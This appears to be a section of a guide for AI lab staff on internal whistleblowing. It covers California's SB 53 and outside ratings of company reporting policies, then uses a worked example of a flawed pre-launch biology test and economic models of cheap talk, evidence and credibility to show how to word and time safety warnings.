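California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees, who are staff in California responsible for assessing or managing risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, quotes the relevant part of the state's Labor Code. A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done in response.

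The engineer probably counts as a covered employee because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a salesperson who hears a customer describe the same danger probably doesn't. Companies can open the channel to everyone, and AIWI reads OpenAI's policy as doing so because the policy doesn't restrict who may use the Integrity Line.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous process, but SB 53 protects her against retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger or violation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel and still lack that protection if the company identified her. SB 53 protects an internal report to someone with authority over the reporter, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so a message to a friend on another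 team may not be protected.

SB 53 also makes a large developer's published framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. An employee who thinks the company has skipped a promised test should therefore check which document contains the promise. Anthropic uses its *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary, so skipping a test promised only in the policy might break a company commitment but not the law.

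According to AIWI, SB 53 also requires companies to report whistleblowing activity to their officers and directors every quarter, and to have a separate process for allegations against senior leaders. Quarterly reports make it harder for a compliance team to hide a pattern of warnings, but they are too slow for a single launch, since directors could first hear of the engineer's concern almost three months after the model came out. AIWI found that OpenAI's January policy mentions neither duty and includes no promise of monthly updates or annual notices of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all of this anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy will not know to expect it.

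The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the reporting channel in less detail but covers more of the conditions around it. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that sign must let staff challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for concerns, and remind workers of the whistleblower policy every year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has declined, so it must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI law.

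### How outside groups rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five categories. It bases the items on international standards for whistleblowing systems and adds some specific to AI. These are the category scores for five of the nine companies in the summer 2026 index.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
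| Channels and access | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

A company can score zero for a practice it has but hasn't disclosed, because the institute gives no points where it finds no information. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its scores are based on older answers. The nearly empty row for oversight is still informative, because it shows that, apart from Meta's training programme, the institute found no evidence that any of the five companies measures whether its system works or has an outsider audit it.

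The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes this as a feature of its Integrity Line. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. The item scores are more useful to an employee than the averages. Anthropic got 10 for its anonymous system but 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 for giving feedback within three months. OpenAI got full marks for both, though its policy makes those promises only for misconduct reports.

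The two groups also disagree about complaints against executives. The institute gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for such complaints, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. The institute counts survey answers as well as published documents, which may explain the difference. An employee with a complaint about an executive should ask the compliance team, or her own lawyer, where it would go.

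AIWI's ratings measure only transparency, so a company can score well with a poor policy. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. Level 1 requires publishing the policy, and Level 2 requires publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI's table puts only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. In a December 2025 article, AIWI also counted Anthropic as having published its policy, at least in part, so the table may be out of date.

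AIWI's separate review of OpenAI's new policy, which does assess quality, found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations for the 2024 version, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations. The remaining gaps include the lack of any appeal for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. A good score for a written policy is also weak evidence of how employees use it day to day. AIWI reports that many of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, and one wrote that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it.

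### Whether the legal department should run the channel

Critics object that a company's lawyers have a conflict of interest when they handle reports against the company. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports through the same legal team that would defend the company if the employee who made the report sued. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI cites, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. A company may also claim attorney-client privilege, the right to keep conversations with its lawyers secret, over discussions of a report. That could deprive a dismissed employee of the evidence she needs.

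Lawyers may still act on a warning despite this objection. A company has a strong interest in learning about a dangerous model before it harms anyone, and its lawyers can explain what a lawsuit would cost. They can also order staff to preserve records, and they know which facts the company must report to the state. A safety team has a conflict of interest too if the report criticises its own test. Companies also lose a chance to fix problems early if everyone avoids their internal channels. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that firms with more reports paid less in fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so the channels may not have caused the difference.

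AIWI also cites research showing that over 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This doesn't by itself show that going outside is safer, because most people report internally first, including three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. Internal reporters would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. The gap between the two figures may mean that internal reports are more dangerous, but the figures describe different groups of people, so they can't be used to calculate the extra risk.

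OpenAI's 2026 policy partly addresses the objection by putting the compliance team in charge of reports, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is from the legal department and the executives. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But in 2026 the institute gave OpenAI and xAI 3 out of 10 for the independence of the person or department receiving reports, Anthropic 5 and Google 8.

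The conflict matters most when a finding would expose the company to liability or implicate an executive. An employee with such a finding has good reason to consult her own lawyer before she files anything. The conflict matters less for a faulty test that the company can still repair, because the lawyers, the engineer and the head of safety all benefit from finding the fault before customers do. Her main risk with the legal department is then delay, which she can reduce by sending the same report to people who can check the test.

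### A model report and its timetable

Suppose the engineer works in California for a company with OpenAI's policy. She finds the cut-off on Monday 1 March, and the launch is on Friday 5 March. Her manager says the launch will go ahead. That afternoon she and a biologist read 20 of the unfinished answers, and enough are correct to justify asking for a delay. On Tuesday morning she sends the head of safety this message.

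> Friday's launch relies on a biology test that I think is invalid. The software cut off 70 of the 200 answers, and the grader marked all 70 as failures. A biologist and I read 20 of them, and 16 were correct up to the cut-off. Our safety framework requires a valid result on this test before launch. I don't know whether the two other tests have the same fault. Please decide by noon on Wednesday whether to postpone the launch for a rerun, which takes a week. The logs are in the team's evaluation folder. My manager has a copy of this message.

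The message gives the head of safety a decision to make and a time to make it. The later steps depend on his answer.

| Date | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, noon | If she has no decision, she sends the report to the chair of the advisory group and files it with compliance through the hotline, under her own name. |
| Thursday 4 March, morning | She phones compliance, asks who is reviewing the report, and asks them to alert the board committee if nobody can decide by evening. |
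| Friday 5 March | If the launch goes ahead, she asks for the rerun to start that day and for a plan to restrict the model if it fails. |
| Friday 12 March | She asks for the result of the rerun. |
| Friday 2 April | She asks compliance for a written update, 30 days after filing. |
| Monday 3 May | If the case is still open, she asks for the second monthly update. |

She gives her name on Wednesday because her manager and the head of safety already know who raised the problem, so an anonymous report would hide little and slow down any questions. She contacts the advisory group directly because waiting for compliance could use up all the time left. Even if OpenAI's two-day target for acknowledging misconduct reports applied to her concern, the acknowledgement could arrive as late as Friday, the day of the launch. She puts the launch date in the subject line because time is short.

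She files the hotline report to create a dated record. If she identifies it as a disclosure under SB 53, it should also entitle her to monthly updates. She copies the relevant sentence of the framework into the report so that compliance can see which commitment is at stake without understanding the test. She links to the logs instead of attaching them because the people who need them can already open the folder.

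If she learned that her manager had deliberately left the cut-off out of the launch papers, she would report that as misconduct, without copying him. She would make this a separate report so that the rerun did not have to wait for the investigation.

The engineer should treat a refusal that gives reasons differently from silence. The head of safety might reply on Wednesday that another team had found the same fault, fixed the software and rerun the test the previous week. She should then ask to see the new result and, if it covers the 70 answers, withdraw her request in writing to everyone who received it. If he replies only that he is comfortable with the risk, she still doesn't know whether he has read the 16 answers, and she should send the report on at noon as planned.

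## Wording the warning: what recipients infer from strong and mild claims

The engineer's message to the head of safety gave counts and a deadline, and it did not call the model dangerous. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a proper test would show the model can help a beginner make a weapon. She sincerely thinks the launch should wait, but she worries that writing "20 percent" will get her only a polite reply, so she considers writing that the model is dangerous instead. But the head of safety knows that anyone who wants a delay has a reason to sound alarmed, and he will read her words with that in mind.

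### How much a free message can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when sender and recipient want somewhat different things. A simple version of their model, which Wolitzky (2024) teaches at MIT in *Lecture 4*, fits a safety warning well.

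The reporter knows the severity of a danger, θ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The recipient knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. He hears her message and chooses a response, a, on the same scale, where 0 means launching as planned and 1 means cancelling the launch. His loss is (a − θ)², so he wants the response to match the danger. Her loss is (a − θ − b)², so at every level of danger she wants a response that is higher by b. An honest engineer will have this bias if, unlike the head of safety, she counts harm to the public that the company would not pay for.

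Suppose b is 0.05 and the recipient takes every number literally. A reporter who sees a danger of 0.30 wants a response of 0.35, so she says 0.35. Once the recipient realises this, he subtracts 0.05, which gives her a reason to add more. Only rough grades such as "low" or "high" can keep their meaning, because she has a reason to inflate any exact number. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the reporter in effect reveals only which interval the danger lies in.

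The borders of these intervals follow from one condition. The recipient answers each grade with its midpoint, because that is the average danger among the cases it covers. A reporter whose case lies exactly on the border θₙ must be indifferent between the two grades, so the response she wants, θₙ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each grade is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. When b is 1/20, the difference is 0.2, so three grades have widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so w is about 0.133. Four grades would not fit, because the amounts added to w would already total 1.2 (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6).

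| Grade | Danger it covers | Share of cases | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 13% | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 33% | 0.30 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 53% | 0.73 |

"High" covers more than half of all cases, so warnings are least precise when the danger is greatest. A reporter who has found a moderate problem of 0.5 and one who has found a near-certain disaster of 0.95 both say "high" and get the same response.

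As the bias grows, the number of grades falls. When b is 1/10 there are only two, with the border between them at 0.3. When b is 1/4 or more there is only one, so the recipient learns nothing and responds with 0.5 whatever he hears. Communication can fail completely even with a small bias, because a reporter whose warnings are always ignored has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, the recipient is right to ignore them.

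Exaggerating doesn't get the reporter a stronger response on average. The average response is 0.5 whether she sends exact numbers or rough grades, because the recipient adjusts for her bias. Her warnings only become less accurate. With three grades, her average loss is about 0.018 and his is 0.016. If she could commit to stating the exact danger, and he believed her, her loss would fall to 0.0025, about a seventh as much, and his would fall to zero. But she can't prove that she has given up exaggerating, and in each case she would still prefer a slightly stronger response.

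Rough grades are still useful. A recipient who heard nothing would lose about 0.083 on average, and the three grades remove about four-fifths of that loss. Reports can be more precise when the facts come in distinct steps. In a variant of one of Wolitzky's examples, the danger can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and a reporter whose bias is below 1/8 tells the exact truth, because claiming the next step up would bring a response further from the one she wants. Whether the software cut off the answers is a question of this kind, since it is hard to exaggerate a yes or a no slightly.

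Comparisons can be credible even when the recipient thinks the reporter would say anything to get her way. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a sale but doesn't mind which one the buyer takes. She can truthfully say which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An engineer with a reputation for opposing launches can similarly tell the head of safety which of her two concerns is worse, but only if she has no separate reason to favour one, such as having built a competitor to the test it criticises.

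### How exaggeration becomes expected

Most people dislike lying, and a company may later compare what an employee wrote with what she knew. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds these deterrents to the model as a penalty for false claims. The penalty grows faster as the claim moves further from the truth. In the paper's main results, the reporter still claims more than she knows in almost every case. The recipient expects this and discounts her claims, so if she makes an accurate statement, he concludes that the danger is smaller than it is.

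Suppose b is 1/20 again and a false claim hurts the reporter half as much as an equally large error in the response. By Kartik's equations, a reporter who sees a danger of 0.3 then claims about 0.4, and the recipient correctly reads this as 0.3. A newcomer who sees 0.3 and claims 0.3 gets a response of about 0.2. Reporters who see a danger above about 0.88 all make the maximum claim, and the recipient responds to each of them as if the danger were about 0.94.

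A recipient who knows exactly how much a reporter exaggerates can subtract that amount and lose no information, except at the top of the scale. Lying hurts the reporter and gains her nothing, but if she alone stopped, her problem would seem smaller than it is. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose firm has a business relationship with the company he covers. Such analysts tend to give inflated recommendations, so a client may take a lukewarm one as a reason to sell.

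In a real lab, people exaggerate by different amounts. Suppose half the staff add 0.1 to what they believe and half add nothing. A claim of 0.4 then means 0.3 from some people and 0.4 from others, and a recipient who can't tell them apart will be wrong about both. Colleagues who are equally honest can also use the same words differently. One engineer might call a fault "severe" because it invalidates a test, while another might use the word only for a fault that could lead to deaths. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who judge whether they are being faithful by a standard that the recipient can't see, such as a checklist score or an internal estimate.

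Bertomeu finds that a label combined with a number conveys more than either alone when the sender's and recipient's interests differ moderately, but that labels alone work better when their interests are nearly the same, because attaching numbers shifts the boundaries between the labels and makes the labels coarser. These are mathematical results about idealised senders, but they suggest that a compulsory severity score won't fix vague language if each team calculates it differently. An engineer can avoid part of the problem by defining her terms, for example by writing that "severe" means the result can't support a launch decision.

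The simple cheap-talk model probably underestimates how honest colleagues are. Kartik notes that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. In an experiment in which senders could use free messages, money or both, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that the results best fitted a model in which lying itself makes the sender worse off. A head of safety who assumes that everyone exaggerates as much as they can get away with will therefore discount many warnings too heavily.

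### Evidence the recipient can check

A reporter who can show what she found has less need for a reputation for honesty. In the models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, a sender can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. *Signaling Games* (2007) describes the extreme case, in which each kind of sender has a signal that no other kind could send. A test log comes close to this case, because an engineer can't point to 70 cut-off answers in the company's records unless they are there.

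Evidence of this kind can be credible even when the two sides want very different things. Suppose the head of safety knows that the engineer has read 20 of the unfinished answers, and he considers every number of correct answers from 0 to 20 equally likely. The more correct answers there are, the stronger her case for a delay. If she doesn't mention the number, he might first assume the average, 10. But an engineer who had found 11 or more would have told him, so he should infer that the number is between 0 and 10, with an average of 5. An engineer who had found 6 to 10 would then have told him too. If he keeps reasoning this way, he will conclude from her silence that none were correct. She should therefore report the number whatever it is, and he can rely on it without trusting her motives.

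This argument fails if the head of safety doesn't know that she read any answers, because he then can't infer anything from her silence. He must also be able to check the evidence before the launch. With a link to one folder and the number of the first faulty answer, a colleague could confirm the cut-off in minutes, while a 40-page analysis might go unread until the following week.

True evidence can also mislead. An engineer who read all 70 unfinished answers could report only the 20 that best supported her view. She can rule this out by drawing the 20 at random before she reads any, and saying so. She should also report evidence against her view, such as a second test that ran properly and gave a low score. The head of safety may already know about that test, and if she left it out, he would wonder what else was missing.

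Checkable evidence covers only part of most AI safety concerns. The engineer can use the log to prove that the software cut off 70 answers, but recipients can't check her 20 percent estimate of what a proper test would show. This is another reason to keep the estimate separate from what she observed.

### Paying to be believed

When a reporter has no proof, she can make her claim more credible by doing something that would not be worthwhile if she didn't believe it. The economist Michael Spence introduced this idea in 1973 with a model of education. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree can be worth the effort only for abler people, so it can signal ability to employers even if the course taught nothing useful.

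An engineer who puts her name to a firm prediction pays mainly if she is wrong. Suppose that getting the rerun is worth $20,000 to her, and that a clean result would cost her $50,000 in lost standing and promotion prospects. If p is the chance that the rerun proves her right, she will stake her name when

20,000 > (1 − p) × 50,000,

which means when p is above 60 percent. A head of safety who knew these figures could infer from her signature that she was at least 60 percent sure.

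Such a signal is a poor requirement for using a reporting channel, however. This engineer is only 20 percent sure, so she would stay silent, but if the possible flaw is serious enough, a company may want to run a cheap test even when the chance of it is below 2 percent. Signing is also less risky for a senior researcher with savings than for a contractor whose visa depends on the job, so a recipient who judged concerns by who dared to sign them could mistake a person's financial or job security for confidence in the concern.

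Staking time is often better than staking a career. Someone who only wants to slow the company down is less likely to spend an evening reading a model's biology answers, because she doesn't expect to find anything. The reading also produces evidence that the head of safety can use, which a damaged career does not. Another modest stake is for an employee to say in advance what result would make her withdraw her request, since she risks some embarrassment if she is wrong. A warning that "something could go badly wrong" carries no such risk, because no test result could contradict it.

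Employees risk the most when they stake their jobs on a warning, but doing so is a poor way to report a single faulty test. An employee who already has another offer gives up little by resigning, and her company loses the person who understands the log.

*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) analyses how a reporter could, in theory, make her exact estimate credible by throwing money away. In the earlier example with b equal to 1/20, she would have to give up 0.1 × θ, paying more to report a greater danger. Her average loss would be about 0.053, nearly three times what she loses by using the three free grades. She therefore has good reason to prefer free messages, as did the senders in the experiment by de Haan and colleagues, who mostly used them. When the two sides' interests moved further apart, communication through free messages tended to fail, and senders with high values to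 report began paying to be believed.

### How managers respond to a challenge

Managers form opinions about the person who warns them as well as estimating the danger, but the models include only the estimate. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) reports three studies comparing employees who challenge existing policies or practices with employees who speak up in support of them. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises the studies.

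The first study used data from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who challenged existing practice more often had lower performance ratings, while those who supported it more often had higher ones. This doesn't show that challenging practice lowered the ratings, because weaker employees may find more to complain about. In the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply strategy for a bookstore chain's new music department. Team leaders again tended to give lower ratings and less support to members who challenged them.

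The second study is small, but it makes it unlikely that poor performance explains the whole effect. None of the three studies involved a danger to life. A manager might welcome a challenge to a faulty weapons test more than one to a stocking plan, or he might resent it more, especially if he had signed off on the launch.

Raising a safety concern usually means challenging a decision, but an engineer can sometimes truthfully present the concern as support for a policy the company already has. For example, the engineer could say "Our framework requires a valid result before launch, and this one isn't valid" instead of "Our launch process is broken." Burris did not test this change of wording, and it would be misleading if the engineer's real complaint were that the policy is too weak.

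In another study, researchers ran three laboratory experiments on what affects how favourably people rate a colleague who speaks up. They varied the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, and whether the message offered a solution and had a positive or negative tone. They also varied its timing and whether the organisation encouraged people to speak. At least one feature each of the speaker, the message and the setting affected the performance ratings. Most of the effects were indirect and depended on whether raters liked the speaker, thought she meant to help others, and found her contribution constructive.

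Offering a solution fits what these raters valued, and it also means less work for the head of safety. A request for a one-week rerun is easier to act on than a complaint about the test. But an employee shouldn't hold back a warning because she has no solution. Someone who finds that a model can evade its monitoring may not know how to fix the problem, but the company still needs to hear about it.

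### Whether careful wording is too easy to ignore

Many people who exaggerate a risk would argue that a careful estimate may not prompt anyone to act. A busy executive who reads "20 percent", for example, may decide that things are probably fine. Experiments on weather warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether probabilities make people less likely to act, because forecasters face the same choice between a plain alarm and a probability.

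In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. A computer aid gave one group only a recommendation to salt or not. Another group also saw the probability of freezing.

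People who saw the probability as well as the recommendation followed the advice more often and made better decisions than people who saw only the recommendation. When the aid used the correct 20 percent threshold, the first group's choices had an expected cost of about $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for the second group's and a best possible figure of $920. The aid's advice to salt was a false alarm 64 percent of the time, which may explain why fewer people followed it without the probability. A slightly stricter threshold produced fewer false alarms but didn't significantly improve compliance or decisions.

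*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experimental study of forecasts and protective action, found that people took the protective action more often when given probabilities than when given unequivocal recommendations. The recommendations conveyed false certainty, which made people more likely to disregard them after earlier false alarms. A forecast that combined the two had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster reached a recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities.

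The objection is partly right. In an earlier experiment with the road-salting task, the threshold for salting was about a 17 percent chance of frost. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, people who saw the probability without any advice salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. They seem to have treated a one-in-five chance as too small to act on. In a later experiment, people who saw both the probability and the advice made better decisions overall, but in that range they still left the roads unsalted 60 percent of the time, about as often as people who saw neither.

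An engineer with a 20 percent estimate is in this position, so along with the number she should say what she wants done and why 20 percent is enough to justify it. In the earlier example the threshold for a halt was 10 percent, and her estimate is twice that. "A 20 percent chance that the result changes" sounds like a statistical detail, so she can also name the harm, as in "a 20 percent chance that this model can help a beginner make a biological weapon."

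Stating a risk as a frequency may also help. In the experiment that combined forecasts with advice, people who read that it would freeze on "20 out of 100 days like this" trusted the forecasts more than the comparison group did, but people who saw the same figure as a percentage did not. Comparing a risk with its usual level also gets attention, but research on medical risks suggests that such comparisons can make people too cautious. An engineer who writes that the danger is ten times the usual level should also state that level, such as 2 percent.

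These experiments differ from a launch decision in two ways. The students made dozens of similar choices and soon saw whether each was right, while a head of safety may see a few such warnings a year and never learn how some of them turned out. Forecasters also base their probabilities on long records, whereas an engineer's 20 percent is a personal judgement, and the head of safety may reasonably ask where it comes from. Calibrated wording, meaning wording as strong as the evidence supports, therefore has to include the reasons for the number.

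### One concern worded three ways

Suppose the model gave 30 correct answers among the 130 it finished, and the company treats a score of 80 out of 200 as dangerous. Suppose also that the engineer chose the 20 unfinished answers at random. In the overstated version, she writes to the head of safety:

> We are about to release a model that helps people build biological weapons. The safety test was a sham, and everyone who approved it should have known. This launch has to stop now.

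The head of safety can't check any of this without asking her what she means, which may take a day. If he opens the log and finds a software fault, he will see that her first sentence goes well beyond the evidence and may doubt the rest. By using the word "sham", she accuses her manager of something she can't show, so the manager is likely to defend himself before looking at the answers. The message could still succeed if the head of safety has never known her to raise an alarm. But if the rerun gives a score of 60, he will remember that she was wrong and may take her next warning less seriously.

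The understated version avoids a quarrel:

> This is minor, but some of the answers on the biology test look truncated. They're probably fine, but it might be worth taking a look at some point.

The head of safety has no reason to connect the message with Friday's launch. In a company where people usually exaggerate, he will assume the problem is even smaller than "small thing" suggests. He will probably forward the message to the test team, who will look at it next week. If the model later helps someone make a weapon, he can truthfully say that nobody told him the result was unreliable, and the engineer's only record will be a message in which she called it "probably fine".

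In the calibrated version she writes:

> Please hold Friday's launch for one week so that we can rerun the biology test. The software cut off 70 of the 200 answers, and the grader marked them all as failures. The model got 30 of the other 130 right, so it would reach our danger threshold of 80 correct answers if 50 of the 70 were right. A biologist and I drew 20 of the 70 at random, and 16 were correct up to the cut-off. Many could still have gone wrong in the final steps, so I put the chance of reaching 80 at about one in five. I am certain that the answers were cut off, but much less certain about that estimate. If the rerun scores below 80, I will withdraw my objection.

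He can confirm the cut-off and the score in a few minutes, and he can see that the case for launching depends on how the unfinished answers would have ended. If he thinks half of them would have gone wrong and puts the chance at 5 percent, the two of them have a specific question to take to the biologist. He may also accept her estimate of one in five and launch anyway because a rival is about to release a similar model. The wording can't prevent that, but he would know her evidence and estimate when he decided.

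## Warning again: how earlier alarms affect the next one

Suppose the head of safety agrees to wait a week, and the rerun gives a score of 60, well below the danger threshold of 80. The engineer withdraws her objection, as she promised, and the company releases the model. Two months later she finds a fault in a different test and writes to him again. He has her new evidence, but he also remembers that her last warning delayed a launch and the rerun showed no danger.

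### Updating on a reporter's record

How much the earlier alarm should count against the engineer depends on how often careful reporters and alarmists raise false alarms. In an invented example, the head of safety assumes that both kinds of reporter flag 80 percent of real problems, but that careful reporters flag 5 percent of harmless cases and alarmists flag 40 percent. One case in ten involves a real problem. Before the engineer's first warning, he was 70 percent sure that she was careful.

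In 1,000 cases, a careful reporter would raise 80 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so 64 percent of the warnings would be right. An alarmist would raise 80 correct warnings and 360 false ones, so only 18 percent would be right. He didn't know which kind she was. Given a 70 percent chance that she was careful, he should have expected 0.7 × 125 + 0.3 × 440 = 219.5 warnings, of which 80 would be right. Her first warning therefore had about a 36 percent chance of being right.

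The rerun then found no danger. An alarmist is eight times as likely as a careful reporter to flag a harmless case, so by Bayes' rule the odds that she is careful fall from 7:3 to 7:24, a probability of about 23 percent. Recalculating with 23 percent in place of 70 gives her next warning a 22 percent chance of being right. If that warning is also false, the odds that she is careful fall to 7:192, and a third warning would have about a 19 percent chance of being right.

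| Her earlier warnings | Chance that she is careful | Chance that her next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 36% |
| One, confirmed | 70% | 36% |
| One, never checked | 40% | 25% |
| One, false | 23% | 22% |
| Two, both false | 4% | 19% |

The first false alarm causes most of her loss of credibility. After two, he is almost sure that she is an alarmist, but even an alarmist's warnings are right 18 percent of the time, nearly twice the base rate. He should act on a warning if the chance that it is right exceeds his threshold, which depends on how bad missing a danger would be compared with a needless delay. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent, and he should keep heeding her warnings after any number of false alarms. If it would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent, and he should heed her first two warnings but not her third.

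A confirmed warning doesn't change a reporter's credibility, because in this example careful reporters and alarmists catch the same share of real problems. An unchecked warning lowers her credibility almost as much as a false one, because alarmists send more warnings. A careful reporter therefore has a personal reason to ask for a check. On average, a check would raise the recipient's confidence that she is careful from 40 to 53 percent. If she were an alarmist, it would lower that confidence to 31 percent.

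She can also win back trust by examining harmless cases and raising no alarm. A careful reporter clears 95 percent of them and an alarmist 60 percent, so five cleared cases more than make up for one false alarm. But the head of safety can count these cases only if he knows about them, so an engineer can give him evidence of her judgement by telling him each month which tests she examined and found sound.

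The example treats carefulness as a fixed trait. If the engineer raised a false alarm because she misread an unfamiliar log format and has since learned to read it, the mistake should count for less.

The threshold rule for raising a concern left out this effect on later warnings. Let R be what a false alarm now would cost by making people less likely to heed the reporter later. The threshold then becomes

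p > (C + R) / (B + C + R).

In the earlier example, a needless delay cost $10 million and averting a disaster saved $990 million. Suppose the engineer is sure to find one more danger of that size during her career, and that a false alarm now would make the company 5 percentage points less likely to heed her warning about it. Then R is $49.5 million, and her threshold rises from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. If she has only a one-in-ten chance of finding another such danger, the threshold is about 1.5 percent. Saving credibility is a good reason to hold back a weak warning only if she expects to need it later.

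### Building credibility and spending it

The head of safety may doubt the engineer's motives as well as her judgement. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In his model, a person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and Sobel also describes when that person benefits from exploiting this credibility. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that the sender in Sobel's model is either a friend, who wants what the recipient wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The friend tells the truth, while the enemy sometimes tells the truth to earn trust and sometimes lies to exploit that trust.

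Suppose an employee secretly wants to hold his company back. He values delaying a minor release at $5,000, delaying the year's main launch at $50,000, and his credibility at $30,000. He will report honestly on minor releases, because a lie that came to light would lose him more than he gained, but he will invent a danger before the main launch, because delaying it is worth more to him than his credibility.

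If Sobel is right, honest reporters warn whenever they find a problem, and dishonest ones do the same until the stakes are high enough to make lying worthwhile. A good record on small matters therefore supports a warning about a major launch less than it seems to, and the recipient should still check the evidence.

Employees who are about to leave no longer have an incentive to protect their reputation at the company, because they won't need anyone there to believe them again. This frees dishonest employees to exaggerate and honest ones to report truths that would have harmed their standing. The timing of a departing employee's warning, such as Jan Leike's in 2024, therefore doesn't by itself make it more or less believable.

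### Staying silent to avoid looking biased

Morris asks what an honest adviser does when people may suspect her of bias. In one of his examples, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would also advise against the policy, so she may recommend it to avoid looking racist. A lab employee faces a similar problem if her managers believe that some staff want to slow the company down whatever the evidence shows.

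In Morris's model, a danger is present half the time. An adviser sees a sign of whether it is there, which is correct with a known probability between 50 and 100 percent. She either warns or reassures the decision maker, who chooses a response. Both then learn whether the danger was present, he revises his opinion of her, and they repeat the process once with a new possible danger. An honest adviser wants the same response as the decision maker, while a biased one always wants a stronger response.

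If the decision maker can learn anything from an adviser's messages, a biased adviser must warn more often than an honest one. Otherwise, warning would not hurt the biased adviser's reputation, and she would warn every time. Warning therefore makes an adviser look more biased, even if she is right.

Suppose the sign is correct 75 percent of the time, the decision maker is 70 percent sure that the adviser is honest, and a biased adviser always warns. If a danger is present, an honest adviser warns with probability 0.75 and a biased one with probability 1. After a correct warning, the chance that she is honest is

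0.7 × 0.75 / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.64.

Her reputation falls from 70 to 64 percent even after a correct alarm, and to 37 percent after a false one. If she reassures him instead, he becomes certain that she is honest, because a biased adviser would never reassure him. He remains certain even if the danger then appears.

An honest adviser who warns of a danger may improve the present decision but lose influence over later ones. Even if she doesn't care about her career, she may stay silent so that people take her later warnings seriously. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the decision maker learns nothing from the adviser's messages. This happens because honest advisers reassure him too often in order to look honest, and biased ones gain by copying them.

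The model predicts that people will warn less often than their evidence justifies. This problem is worst when the present decision matters little compared with later ones, so an engineer is more likely to keep quiet about a small fault than about a weapons test four days before launch. Receiving few complaints about small faults therefore doesn't prove that there are few.

Advisers give honest warnings again under several changes to the assumptions. An adviser who can prove afterwards what she saw, as the engineer could with her log, no longer needs to hide it. An adviser who dislikes lying for its own sake is also more likely to speak.

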